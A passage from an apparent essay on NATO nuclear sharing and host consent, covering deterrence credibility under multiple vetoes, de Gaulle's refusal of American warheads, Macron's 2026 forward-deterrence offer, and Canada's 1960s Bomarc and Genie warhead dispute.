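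Hosts thus had real influence over planning and basing, and could refuse to let their own crews take part. None of them could order the use of an American weapon against the president's wishes, and proposals that might have allowed it, such as Knorr's majority vote, were never adopted. Lutsch does not claim that hosts had this power, and he describes the allies under American protection as "dependencies, or protectorates".

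### Whether more voices weaken deterrence

In *Who Holds the Keys* (Insight Turkey, 2026), Kabaoğlu argues that NATO's nuclear arrangements have become less credible as more states have gained a say. Nuclear sharing originally relied on agreements between the United States and one host at a time, which made decisions easier to reach. After the Cold War, NATO admitted eastern European members who feared Russia more than the existing hosts did. In Kabaoğlu's account, this ended the consensus for withdrawing more weapons and turned two-party arrangements into a collective one, and President Putin exploited the resulting weakness when he made nuclear threats at the start of the Ukraine war.

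The invented figures from the Thor example show why the number of vetoes matters. Suppose again that each government independently approves a justified use with probability 0.9 and a mistaken one with probability 0.05.

| Who must agree | Chance of approving a justified use | Chance of approving a mistaken use |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Both of two governments | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
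| All of fifteen governments | 0.21 | Almost 0 |
| Any three of five governments | 0.99 | 0.001 |

An enemy would have little reason to fear a deterrent that needed fifteen approvals. A majority vote among five governments does better than a single government's decision on both measures, but only if the United States accepts that its allies can outvote it on the use of its own weapons.

NATO has never adopted either rule for American warheads, so any loss of credibility must come from delay, or from a president's reluctance to act against divided allies. The Ukraine war is doubtful evidence of this. Ukraine was not a NATO member, and the United States and its allies could send it tanks or aircraft without a collective nuclear decision. When American officials feared in autumn 2022 that Russia might use a nuclear weapon, the United States itself threatened "catastrophic consequences".

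Lutsch had argued the opposite ten years before Kabaoğlu's article, saying that confidential consultation in peacetime makes American protection more credible. He quotes Denis Healey, the British defence minister, who told the NPG in 1969 that countries on the front line would leave vital decisions to others if they could first think the problem through and agree in principle on what to do.

This can work because the host already has a veto over its own crews. If peacetime planning raised the host's chance of approving a justified use from 0.7 to 0.9, and the American chance stayed at 0.9, the chance that both would approve would rise from 0.63 to 0.81. Consultation can therefore strengthen deterrence by preparing the governments whose consent is already needed. It can weaken deterrence if it gives another government a veto, because that would lower the chance that all of them approve.

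During the Cold War, West German officials wanted to be consulted, but they also feared that a late decision would mean more destruction inside Germany, so they saw advantages in leaving the final decision to Washington. Kamp thinks there is less need for haste today, because Russia could not overrun western Europe as quickly as NATO once expected the Soviet Union to.

Some European governments are starting nuclear consultations among themselves. The Alphen Group's *For Germany, the plot thickens toward a US-optional nuclear deterrent* (2026) describes a plan by Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron to extend the Franco-German nuclear dialogue to other European members of NATO. Poland, Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands, Belgium and Greece have expressed interest. If Britain joined too, the dialogue would become a European forum modelled on the Nuclear Planning Group.

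## Convincing a host that release would come: France's refusal

NATO's consultation rules let an ally argue for or against a nuclear strike but could not make an American president order one. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in France in June 1958, thought it unsafe for France to depend on a president giving that order. He refused to store American warheads on French soil, built a French nuclear force, and in 1966 took France out of NATO's integrated military command. Sixty years later, France is offering to help protect its neighbours with that force, and they have to decide how far to trust a French president to use it.

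### The argument against relying on Washington

The Gaullist case has five steps:

1. Soviet missiles can reach American cities.
2. If the United States used nuclear weapons to defend France, the Soviet Union could destroy those cities in return.
3. No president would accept this to save an ally. In the usual phrase, none would trade New York for Paris.
4. French forces cannot use an American warhead unless the president releases it.
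5. So an American warhead does not guarantee the defence of France, even if it is stored there and a French pilot would carry it.

American cities became vulnerable to missiles only at the end of the 1950s, but some French officers had expected this. The Boston broadcaster WGBH later interviewed a Frenchman, apparently Pierre Gallois, an air force officer who had worked at NATO's headquarters. He said that while the Americans were out of reach, he had no doubt they would use atomic weapons from the start of any serious attack on Europe. He expected them to "try to reduce the atomic commitments" once they could be attacked too. He recalled that General Lauris Norstad agreed and told him to inform the French government.

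De Gaulle's own public claim was weaker than the third step. At his press conference of 14 January 1963, which Courrière (1963) reported in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*, he said that nobody, especially nobody in America, could say whether, where, when or how American nuclear weapons would be used to defend Europe. He also called those weapons the essential guarantee of world peace and praised President Kennedy's determination over Cuba. He was calling release uncertain without ruling it out. That uncertainty is enough to show that France had no guarantee, but not that the Soviet Union would dare to attack, since an attacker might fear even an uncertain reply.

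Gallois went further, arguing in his writings from 1960 onwards that nuclear weapons were making alliances obsolete because no state would risk annihilation for another. But he thought a medium-sized country could protect itself without matching the Soviet arsenal, as long as it could do more damage than its conquest was worth. He called this proportional deterrence.

De Gaulle had another argument that did not depend on missiles. On 3 November 1959 he told officers at the École Militaire in Paris that the defence of France had to be French, and that if France fought a war, it had to be France's war. According to *Discours de Charles de Gaulle devant l'Ecole militaire de Saint-Cyr* (1959), he held that a government exists to defend the country and loses its justification if it gives up that responsibility. He said France could make or buy its atomic weapons, but they had to belong to France.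 The speech was private until it leaked and the French authorities released it, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*.

No American promise could have met this second argument, since it would apply even if release were certain. France also had motives older than de Gaulle's presidency, and the previous government had already set a deadline of 1960 for the first nuclear test. François de Rose, a French diplomat, said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956 showed politicians why they needed the bomb, but that the crisis did not really make the French doubt American protection. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* gives more weight to doubts about the American commitment, but it also mentions two world wars and the wish for a marker of power.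 Greater American credibility could therefore only partly solve Washington's problem.

### De Gaulle's demand for joint decisions

De Gaulle first asked for a share in American decisions. In *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), which he sent to Washington and London that September, he wrote that the allies shared the risks of crises like the recent ones in the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait, but not the decisions. He wanted a new organisation, with France as a direct member, to make joint decisions on world security and draw up strategic plans, including for the use of nuclear weapons. He said France would not expand its part in NATO until it got this.

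The memorandum mainly concerned the danger that the United States would start a war elsewhere and drag France into it. A French veto would have reduced this danger. In 1963 de Gaulle stressed the opposite danger, that the United States would stay out of a nuclear war when France needed it, and a veto would not have helped with that. A French bomb let France retaliate if the United States held back, but did not help it restrain the United States over Taiwan. De Gaulle wanted both a veto over American weapons and assured access to weapons of his own.

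De Gaulle wanted a far wider veto than any host had obtained. Britain could stop the launch of the Thor missiles on its own territory, but de Gaulle wanted the West to need the agreement of three governments before it started a nuclear war anywhere. That would have let Paris block the use of bombers based in Nebraska. The 1959 *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* described the United States as "unwilling or unable" to meet the French requests fully. The United States offered three-way talks instead.

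### The American bombers leave France

The quarrel soon extended to the American air bases in France. According to Prospect's *The way we were*, de Gaulle had asked Norstad at a briefing in 1958 where the American nuclear weapons in France were and what their targets were. Norstad said he could answer only in private. After their staffs left, he said he still could not answer. De Gaulle replied that no French leader would ever hear such an answer again.

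In March 1959 France withdrew its Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. On 11 June Norstad told the North Atlantic Council that he planned to move nine American squadrons out of France, because the French would not allow the atomic weapons the aircraft needed to be stocked there. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the French representative answered that France would grant no storage rights until it was satisfied on worldwide strategic planning. The United States announced the move on 8 July.

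About 200 aircraft moved from France to Britain and West Germany. Fackler's *De Gaulle and the nuclear key* (1959), an article in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, describes the loss to France as mainly political. The aircraft made up about a tenth of the strength of two allied tactical air forces, which could still use them from their new bases. Fackler thought France wanted the "second key" that Britain had for Thor, but the French representative had asked for much more.

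Later in 1959 de Gaulle offered terms for allowing the stockpiles. In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, he wrote that he expected an arrangement to be possible once France, the United States and Britain agreed that starting an atomic war anywhere required a joint decision. He thought the coming French bomb would make this easier. The United States did not accept the condition, and American nuclear weapons did not return to French bases while de Gaulle was president.

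France risked little by refusing, because American aircraft in West Germany still stood between France and the Soviet army. De Gaulle could doubt American protection and still benefit from it. A front-line country would have taken a much greater risk by sending the aircraft away.

Many French politicians disliked de Gaulle's policy. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of its October 1960 debate, one deputy complained that banning American weapons from French territory would antagonise France's partners rather than strengthen the alliance. The government was asking for $1.3 billion over five years to build 50 medium-range bombers, a few missiles and a nuclear submarine. Time's *France* reports that members of the finance and defence committees thought this was a lot of money for a force that would still be much weaker than the American and Soviet ones. Others pointed out that West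 Germany might get American-armed Polaris missiles for free, simply by cooperating with NATO.

### Polaris for Britain and France

In December 1962 Kennedy met Harold Macmillan at Nassau. Kennedy had decided to cancel Skybolt, an American missile that Britain needed to keep its nuclear bombers useful. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing it, but Macmillan doubted it would work and asked about the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

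The terms appear in the *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962). The United States would supply the missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO and use it to defend the alliance, except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake". Both governments also promised to work towards a multilateral NATO force.

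Under this agreement, unlike the one for Thor, no American officer would hold a key, so Britain would have assured access to the missiles once they were aboard its submarines. Britain would still depend on American supplies, as it had with Thor, but withholding spare parts takes months or years to weaken a force, whereas withholding a key or a code stops it at once.

Kennedy made a similar offer to France, though its details were vague. The French ambassador in Washington reported on 31 December that Kennedy saw it as an "opening" for discussion, according to a summary by the historical archive CVCE. De Gaulle answered "Are you really sure?" when a journalist reminded him that Kennedy was offering him the missiles.

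De Gaulle turned the offer down at the January press conference. He said Polaris missiles would be useless to France because it had neither submarines to launch them nor thermonuclear warheads to put on them, and that by the time it had both, it would probably have its own missiles. Britain already had the warheads, partly thanks to the cooperation that Congress had allowed in 1958, and lacked only a modern way to deliver them, which Polaris provided.

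De Gaulle also distrusted the link to a multilateral force. In theory a country could take its weapons back in an emergency, but he doubted that it could do so in the middle of a nuclear war, because he expected shared plans and communications to get in the way. Macmillan relied on the "supreme national interests" clause for that same situation, and Britain trusted that it could use the clause because its own crews would have the missiles. According to Time, de Gaulle had also told his ministers that France could not both accept Polaris and carry on with its national effort.

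The Cuban missile crisis two months earlier had made his position easier to defend at home. The Spectator (1963) observed that the crisis seemed to confirm his warning that the allies might be drawn into a war without being consulted. It also seemed to confirm that deterrence worked when a nuclear power defended its own essential interest, but left open whether it would work when the interest was another country's.

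### French units with American warheads

De Gaulle's refusal applied to French territory, but French forces in West Germany trained to use American nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, much as German and British forces there did. The French units had F-100 fighter-bombers at Lahr and Bremgarten, Honest John rockets, and Nike anti-aircraft missiles. As elsewhere, the warheads stayed in American custody. France and the United States signed the necessary agreement for cooperation in July 1961, while de Gaulle was president.

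This arrangement fits badly with de Gaulle's 1959 speech, in which he insisted that atomic weapons belong to France. It was probably a stopgap. France had no small nuclear weapons of its own, and without American ones its troops would have been less well armed against a Soviet attack than the allied units beside them. The warheads were also on German soil, so they did not raise the question of French sovereignty that the bases in France did.

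In March 1966 de Gaulle wrote to President Johnson that France's will to rule itself was "incompatible with a defence organisation where she is subordinate". French forces in Germany left NATO command on 1 July. The United States, which had provided them with nuclear support as part of their NATO role, ended that support and kept the warheads. France still owned the aircraft and rockets, but its troops in Germany had no nuclear weapons for about six years, until France got its own tactical nuclear bombs in 1972. Its own short-range nuclear missile, Pluton, followed in 1974.

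American custody worked as intended. Because the warheads had never been in French hands, Washington did not have to seize them from a departing ally. Gaullists saw the loss as more evidence that a weapon whose release another country controlled could be withdrawn when relations soured. But France had chosen to leave the command, so the episode does little to show whether the United States would have withheld the weapons from a loyal ally under attack.

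The withdrawal from NATO's command had critics in France too. In *Address given by René Pleven to the French National Assembly* (1966), the former prime minister complained that the government was sending American and Canadian troops away without getting a single Soviet soldier out of eastern Europe in return.

### The case against small forces

The American reply came mainly from Robert McNamara, who called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and unconvincing as a deterrent in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. A surprise attack might destroy them on the ground. If they survived, their owner would have to fire at Soviet cities and could expect to be obliterated. McNamara also wanted the United States to spare Soviet cities at the start of a nuclear war, to give Moscow a reason to spare Western ones. A separate French strike on Moscow would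 ruin that plan. He later said he hadn't meant Britain, whose bombers followed plans agreed with the Americans.

The French political thinker Raymond Aron disputed Gallois's argument in *Le Grand Débat* (1963). He accepted that American vulnerability had made the guarantee less certain, but thought the guarantee still had value, particularly while large numbers of American soldiers were in Europe and would be fighting from the first day of a war. He also thought Gallois should have applied his doubts about America to France. If an American president would hesitate to risk New York, a French president would have at least as much reason to hesitate before starting a nuclear exchange that would destroy all of France. Aron still saw some value in the French force, chiefly as insurance against a future that nobody could predict.

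De Gaulle's defence minister, Pierre Messmer, said in another interview for WGBH that de Gaulle answered the charge of weakness by saying the force would grow. It grew from bombers, which went on alert in 1964, to include missile submarines, the first of which began its patrols in January 1972. Submarines are hard to find, so they largely dealt with McNamara's point about a surprise attack. Aron's point still applied, because a French president would have to choose whether to retaliate against a country that could destroy France.

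### How much certainty deterrence needs

Defenders of American protection replied more generally that an attacker can be deterred without being sure of retaliation. Britain's Denis Healey later offered the rule of thumb that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed a 95% chance to feel reassured.

Suppose an attacker would gain *G* if nobody retaliated and lose *L* if somebody did, and estimates the chance of retaliation at *p*. The attack's expected value is then (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

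| Loss from retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% |
| 19 times the gain | 5% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

With his 5%, Healey therefore in effect assumed that Moscow would lose about 19 times as much in a nuclear war as it could gain by conquest. The real ratio is unknown, but it could easily have been higher if the war destroyed the Soviet Union's largest cities.

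The same formula clarifies the quarrel between Gallois and McNamara. If the French force could inflict a loss four times the gain from conquering France, deterrence would require Moscow to believe that France was at least 20% likely to fire. Gallois thought a country defending its own existence could easily meet that threshold. If a surprise attack first destroyed nine-tenths of the force, the loss would fall to 0.4 times the gain, and Moscow would have to believe that retaliation was more than 71% likely. Much of the disagreement in 1962 was therefore about whether French bombers would survive.

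This does not show that the Gaullists were wrong about the guarantee. A small chance of release could deter the Soviet Union, but no French government would willingly risk its cities on it, because Moscow was deciding whether to start a war, while Paris was considering what would happen if deterrence failed. The formula also works best for a large attack, because a president is less likely to release nuclear weapons over a small border seizure, and the attacker knows that.

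The NATO allies eventually recognised, in the Ottawa declaration of June 1974, that the British and French nuclear forces added to the alliance's overall deterrence. An attacker who was confident that the United States would hold back would still have to consider that France might use its own weapons.

### Macron's forward deterrence

In a speech on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base of the French missile submarines, President Emmanuel Macron offered European allies what he called forward deterrence. France now had to persuade them to trust the kind of promise it had once refused to rely on.

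Macron set out his terms in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026). Allies can take part in French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and receive French strategic aircraft on temporary deployments. Spreading the aircraft across the continent would make them harder for an enemy to target. In return, the allies would help with early warning, air defence and long-range conventional strikes. Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark had agreed to join the dialogue.

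France will not share the final decision on a strike, its planning or its execution, and it alone will define its vital interests. It will give no guarantee "in the strict sense". Macron said a rigid guarantee would be unwise because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. He also ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and stopped publishing the total.

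Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes Macron's offer as an update of Gaullist policy. That is true for France, but the offer leaves its allies closer to the position that de Gaulle rejected, because a foreign president would decide whether to risk his own cities for them. Macron defends leaving that decision uncertain with much the same argument that Healey made for the United States. *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne*, a post by strategicsimplicity, argues that France's attachment to autonomy creates a problem that American strategists of the early Cold War would recognise.

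Geography makes a French threat to fight for Germany easier to believe than an American one, because a war that reached the Rhine would threaten France far more directly. This advantage is smaller for Estonia or Finland. The allies also do not have to choose between French and American protection, because Macron presented his offer as an addition to NATO's nuclear mission. If Moscow saw a 5% chance of American retaliation and an independent 5% chance of French retaliation, the chance of at least one would be 9.75%. The French threat would add less if both presidents were likely to hesitate for the same reasons.

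The allies have responded well so far. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) finds that European partners welcomed the speech and that it kept a relative consensus in French politics. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026) reported in July that Nörvenich air base, near Cologne, had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable French Rafale fighter.

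In October, France and Britain practised an airborne nuclear strike together for the first time. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) called this a revolution for a French force that had always operated alone. Days later, Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that ten countries were now working with France. In November, Sweden held its first joint deterrence exercise with France, without nuclear weapons, according to Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026).

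Whether the offer will last is less certain. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz (2026), in *Macron's Nuclear Gamble*, treat French domestic politics as a serious threat to it. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and everything Macron has promised depends on who holds that office. Exercises and shared procedures may make the policy awkward to abandon, but they cannot oblige his successor to use nuclear weapons.

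### A French dual key

In *Towards a French nuclear umbrella?*, Bardio (2025) asks whether France could replace the United States in the existing sharing arrangements, with French weapons at allied bases and allied aircraft to carry them. He concludes that this is technically possible but politically difficult.

The aircraft are the first obstacle. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands have the F-35 or are buying it, and it can carry American B61 bombs but not the French ASMP-A, a nuclear missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. The hosts could buy Rafales, adapt their existing aircraft to the missile, or wait for France to design a new bomb. Bardio considers these options achievable in the medium term, but notes that Fayet thinks France is very unlikely to share the technology of the only nuclear missile its aircraft carry.

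France would also be short of warheads. It had about 290 when Bardio wrote, nearly all deployed or ready to deploy. Replacing the roughly 100 American bombs in Europe would have taken about a third of the arsenal from its existing tasks, so Bardio expected France to need more. France had close to 550 at the end of the Cold War, when its economy was much smaller. Macron's increase may provide the extra warheads, though he did not say that any of them would go to allied bases.

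Hosts might also dislike French doctrine. France rejects battlefield use of nuclear weapons but reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot before full retaliation. If the shot came from a German base, the enemy could retaliate against Germany. France also does not belong to the NPG, so the partners would need another forum to agree on when to use the weapons. Bardio suggests one within the European Union, but only for willing members, since Austria and Ireland oppose nuclear weapons.

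Bardio's hardest question is why allies should trust a French guarantee when France built its own bomb because it did not trust the American one. He thinks nearby countries could find a French system more credible than an American one, but that countries further east would have the same doubt. A dual key would not remove that doubt, because the host would gain only a veto, and needing both governments to agree would slow the decision. Bardio therefore expects the arrangement to be more useful as a political symbol than as a military deterrent. He argues that the protection would be more convincing if a European authority controlled the weapons, but Macron has ruled out sharing the decision to use them. Under Macron's offer, a host can refuse to receive French aircraft but has no veto over their use once they are there.

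## Holding consent at home: Canada's Bomarc and Genie dispute

Charles de Gaulle refused American warheads because he did not want France to depend on them. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, ordered missiles and aircraft that depended on American warheads, then put off deciding whether to accept the warheads for more than two years. His government fell in February 1963, while the missiles were still in their shelters without warheads. The next government agreed to accept them six months later.

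### Buying the missiles first

Soviet bombers would have had to cross Canada to reach most targets in the United States. The two countries' joint air-defence command, NORAD, wanted to shoot them down as far north as possible, and Canada chose two nuclear weapons for this. The Bomarc was a ground-launched anti-aircraft missile that flew like a pilotless plane and could reach targets 25 kilometres up. Canada had 28 at North Bay, Ontario, and 28 at La Macaza, Quebec. The Genie was an unguided rocket, and each of Canada's CF-101 Voodoo interceptors could carry two. *Secrets of the BOMARC* (Maloney, 2014) puts the yield of the Bomarc's warhead at 7 to 10 kilotons and the Genie's at about 2.

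The air force wanted nuclear warheads because a conventional weapon might bring down a bomber and leave its hydrogen bomb to explode near the ground. Air Commodore E. M. Reyno wrote in 1962 that the only way to avoid the fallout was to "cook" the bomber with a nuclear weapon high in the air. Canada also gave its forces in Europe nuclear roles, with Starfighter strike aircraft and Honest John rockets that needed American warheads.

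Diefenbaker announced the Bomarc order in September 1958. According to Legion Magazine, he told Parliament the next year that the missile needed a nuclear warhead to be effective, although another article in the magazine says the public learned this only in 1960. The N.Z. Press Association's *Canada and America* reported that Canada signed an agreement for cooperation in May 1959 but still needed a separate agreement before any warheads could arrive.

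In December 1960 the cabinet decided that the forces should have missiles, bases and training ready for American warheads "if and when the adoption of these weapons is considered necessary". The purchases could therefore go ahead while ministers, who disagreed about whether to accept the warheads, put off that decision.

*The Missing Essential Part* (Maloney, 2014) describes how this hampered the air force. Without the further agreement, the Americans could not show Canadian engineers the full specifications for storing warheads. The Bomarc project office passed on a sketch labelled "Floor Plan for Canadian Ordnance Facility". For the Genies, the engineers built storage sites at Ottawa and North Bay to their own designs, while the Americans were replacing their standard design with one the Canadians were not allowed to see. In May 1961 the head of the air force, Air Marshal Hugh Campbell,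 warned the defence minister that the North Bay missile squadron would be "useless" without warheads.

Buying missiles made it harder for Canada to refuse the warheads, just as supplying missiles made it harder for Washington to withhold them. By early 1963 Canada had more than $700 million of equipment designed to carry nuclear weapons, and if it refused the warheads it would have had to scrap that equipment or find another use for it.

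### Green and Harkness

Howard Green, the external affairs minister, was campaigning for international disarmament and believed he could not do so credibly if Canada accepted nuclear weapons. Douglas Harkness, the defence minister, thought the government had settled the matter when it bought the Bomarc, which had no conventional warhead. The Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada* quotes his view that it was "unreasonable to secure the Bomarc without the nuclear warhead".

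Canada could have followed Harkness and armed the missiles or followed Green and given them up, and either policy could have worked. In August 1962, Campbell told Harkness that if Canada went without warheads, it should be ready to return the Bomarcs and Voodoos to the United States. He hated the idea, because it would have left the country's air defence largely to American aircraft. Under a 1957 arrangement, those aircraft could already carry Genies over parts of Canada during an air-defence alert, so refusing the warheads would not have kept nuclear weapons out of a war over Canada.

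Diefenbaker wanted to keep both ministers. Time's *Canada Nuclear Impasse* reported that in 1962 he said Canada preferred to leave its missiles unarmed but could equip its forces with nuclear weapons immediately if war came. The armed forces had been telling the government that such quick arming was impossible. Campbell estimated that preparing the Bomarc sites would take 90 days. He also doubted that the United States would keep scarce technicians and transport aircraft waiting for Canada during an emergency of its own.

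### The missing part

The Cuban missile crisis tested Diefenbaker's position. On 24 October 1962 Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked Canada to raise its alert, disperse its interceptors and let nuclear weapons into the country. Ministers avoided the last request. The air force armed its Voodoos with conventional warheads, and Time called the Bomarcs "as useless as spitballs".

Maloney, citing the Canadian general Chester Hull, reports that American transports flew some Bomarc warheads to North Bay during the crisis anyway. Because other accounts date the first delivery to the end of 1963, Hull's recollection alone is weak evidence for such a serious breach of government policy.

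The crisis shook the cabinet, which agreed unanimously to reopen talks with Washington. On 1 November, Green himself told the American embassy that Canada was willing to negotiate (McKercher 2009, *Not easy, smooth, or automatic*). He proposed keeping the Bomarc warheads in the United States and moving them to Canada only in an emergency.

Canadian and American officials met in Ottawa in late November and early December. Stevenson's *Nuclear Secrets and Interpretations of the Diefenbaker Government's Demise, 1962-63* reconstructs the options from records that were closed to historians for decades. The United States could have kept the warheads aboard transport aircraft on permanent standby, or the Voodoos could have flown south to collect their Genies. Keeping aircraft on standby was expensive, and sending the Voodoos south would have taken interceptors away from their stations just when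 bombers might be coming.

The negotiators then concentrated on keeping nearly complete weapons in Canada and one essential part of each in the United States. For the Bomarc, that part would have been the warhead's arming plug, and for the Genie, either a power cable or the rack that ejected the rocket. American custodians in Europe also withheld arming plugs, but they kept them in the same country as the weapons.

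| Method | Estimated time to arm |
|---|---|
| Fly complete warheads to a Bomarc site, with no preparation | 6 days for half a squadron, 9 days for all of it |
| Fly in the missing part for the Bomarcs | Just under 3 hours |
| Fly in the missing part for the Genies | 1 to 4 hours |

Harkness expected two to three hours' warning of a bomber attack and wanted the weapons ready within two. Air Chief Marshal Frank Miller, the chairman of the chiefs of staff, had warned that there might be only an hour. Campbell's successor, Larry Dunlap, thought the two governments would need about an hour to arrange a delivery of warheads, plus the time Canadian ministers took to decide. If arranging delivery of the missing parts also took an hour, the Bomarcs would have been ready almost four hours after the warning, when the bombers would probably have reached their targets. The quickest Genie method would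 have taken about two hours, with no time to spare for bad weather or delays in cabinet.

To solve this, the negotiators proposed flying the parts north when NORAD reached a specified level of alert, without waiting for anyone to detect bombers. That would have left plenty of time in a crisis that built up over days, as the Cuban one did. But the plan would have depended on Canada's willingness to go on alert, and Diefenbaker had just held back for days while American forces were already at a higher state of readiness. An official in the Privy Council Office, which serves the cabinet, pointed out that ministers would also be reluctant to fly in nuclear weapons during a crisis, because it would look as if the government expected war.

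A surprise attack would have been even harder to defend against. NORAD's planners expected in 1958 that a few infiltrating bombers would strike first, followed by a mass raid 8 to 24 hours later. The missing parts could not have arrived in time for the first bombers, but they might have arrived before the mass raid if the airfields, aircraft and communications had survived.

Harkness concluded that the scheme's only purpose was to let the government say it held no nuclear weapons on Canadian soil. Even that claim would have been debatable, since every part of the weapons except a plug or a cable would have been in Canada.

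Green and Harkness met their American counterparts in Paris on 14 December. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reported afterwards that there was "no point in moving away from where we are to something so contrived". The existing missiles would have taken days to arm, and cutting that to three hours would have been a large improvement, so his objection is reasonable only if the alternative was fully armed missiles. The better argument for refusing was political, since accepting a poor arrangement would have given Canada less reason to agree to a good one and might have led other hosts to ask for the same terms.

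### From Norstad's visit to the election

General Lauris Norstad, NATO's retiring supreme commander, came to Ottawa on 3 January 1963 to say goodbye. At a press conference, a reporter asked whether Canada would fail to meet its NATO commitments if it did not accept nuclear weapons for its aircraft in Europe. "I believe that's right," Norstad said. Miller, sitting with him, confirmed that Canada had made the commitment.

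Lester Pearson, the leader of the Liberal opposition, had long opposed nuclear weapons for Canada, but on 12 January he announced that Canada should honour its commitments by accepting the warheads. His defence critic, Paul Hellyer, had pressed him to change party policy after finding low morale among Canadian troops in Europe. Diefenbaker could no longer count on the Liberals to share his dislike of the weapons while he put off the issue.

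Four ministers, including Green and Harkness, examined the record and concluded that Canada was obliged to acquire the warheads. Diefenbaker rejected their report. On 25 January he spoke to the House of Commons for almost two hours and revealed the secret talks with Washington. He argued that the recent British-American agreement at Nassau on Polaris missiles had changed Western defence, and that the threat from bombers was giving way to one from missiles. A newspaper report headed *Canada May Reject Warheads* noted that he never rejected the warheads outright. Three days later Harkness told reporters that the speech had set out "a definite policy for the acquisition of nuclear arms".

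The new American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, called the speech a "masterpiece" of deception and urged Washington to correct the record publicly. Officials drafted a press release, although Canada's ambassador warned that a statement would damage relations. The State Department issued the release on the evening of 30 January. According to Time, Rusk approved it, and the Canadian government had 30 minutes' notice.

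N.Z. Press Association's *N. American Defence Row* quotes the release at length. The department stated that the continent would need defences against bombers throughout the 1960s and that the Nassau agreement did not affect Canada's obligations. It complained that Canada had not yet proposed any arrangement "sufficiently practical to contribute effectively to North American defence". The release contradicted Diefenbaker on almost every point without naming him.

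Diefenbaker called it an "unwarranted intrusion in Canadian affairs". Harkness still could not get a firm commitment to the warheads and resigned on 4 February. The government lost a confidence vote the next day. The trade minister, George Hees, also left the cabinet. He said in The Press' *Resignation in Canada* (1963) that he had no alternative because nothing would be done to meet his position. The Liberals won the most seats in the 8 April election, though not a majority, and Pearson became prime minister.

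### Why the government fell

Historians have argued since the 1960s about how much the United States contributed to Diefenbaker's fall, a debate that McKercher surveys. The philosopher George Grant saw a plot by business interests, the Liberals and Washington. Jocelyn Ghent thought the American ambassador and cooperation between the two countries' armed forces helped bring Diefenbaker down. Peyton Lyon blamed the prime minister's growing inability to act or to explain why he had not acted.

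American officials hoped to weaken Diefenbaker. Lawrence Legere, a White House aide, advised President Kennedy on 21 January to "stand fast" in the negotiations, partly because this could add to the prime minister's difficulties before an election. Eight days later, while helping to draft the press release, Legere reported that its facts would provide "ammunition" for Diefenbaker's opponents in and outside his party. Stevenson regards this as part of a campaign to destabilise his government. McKercher thinks the officials mainly wanted to settle the nuclear question after years of patience. The documents support both readings, since weakening Diefenbaker was one way to settle the question.

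But the release worked only because the government was already fragile. It had lacked a majority since the 1962 election, so the other parties could defeat it by voting together. Robert Thompson, leader of the small Social Credit party, condemned the American statement as "blatant undiplomatic interference" but still voted against Diefenbaker. Canada also had serious economic problems, and in late January an American embassy report described the government as hesitant about those too. The opposition's formal charge was "lack of leadership" and "confusion and indecision in dealing with national and international problems", which covered much more than warheads.

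The nuclear dispute is probably why the government fell that week, since it drove out the defence minister and gave the opposition parties a common complaint. Diefenbaker may not have lasted much longer even without it. The election was also not simply a vote for nuclear weapons. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bomarc Missile Crisis* says only that the issue contributed to his party's defeat.

### Misjudgments in Ottawa and Washington

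Diefenbaker thought he could decide about the warheads whenever he liked, but refusing them became more expensive with each purchase, and accepting them became more embarrassing with each year of promises about disarmament. He also seems to have misread the public. In December 1962 he told Harold Macmillan that opposition to storing nuclear weapons in Canada was as strong as ever, but Canadians on the whole appear to have supported acquiring them. Green also misjudged the politics. When Pearson changed his policy, Green wrote to his family that it "takes us off several hooks".

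The Americans mistakenly treated Canada's orders for missiles and aircraft as settling the question of the warheads. The cabinet had approved the orders partly because they left that question open. The Americans had dealt closely with Canadian officers who wanted the weapons, but those officers could not consent on behalf of a cabinet that included Green.

The officials who drafted the press release also told Legere that it would not provoke Diefenbaker into an anti-American outburst. It provoked one immediately, and even Pearson called the statement "surprising". The United States got the government it preferred, but it had taken a considerable risk, because Diefenbaker could campaign against American interference. If he had won, it would have faced a prime minister with a popular mandate to refuse the warheads.

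### The August 1963 agreement

Pearson met Kennedy in May, and on 16 August their governments exchanged notes on providing warheads for Canadian forces. The United States kept custody of the warheads, and Canadian forces could use them only if the president released them and the Canadian government authorised their use, so each government had a veto. Pearson used the American custody to defend the agreement at home. He said the agreement did not increase the number of governments with nuclear weapons "at their independent disposal" (The Press, *Canada’s H-Bombs*, 1963). He also said Canada could repudiate it by writing another note, and he expected to have a hotline to Kennedy.

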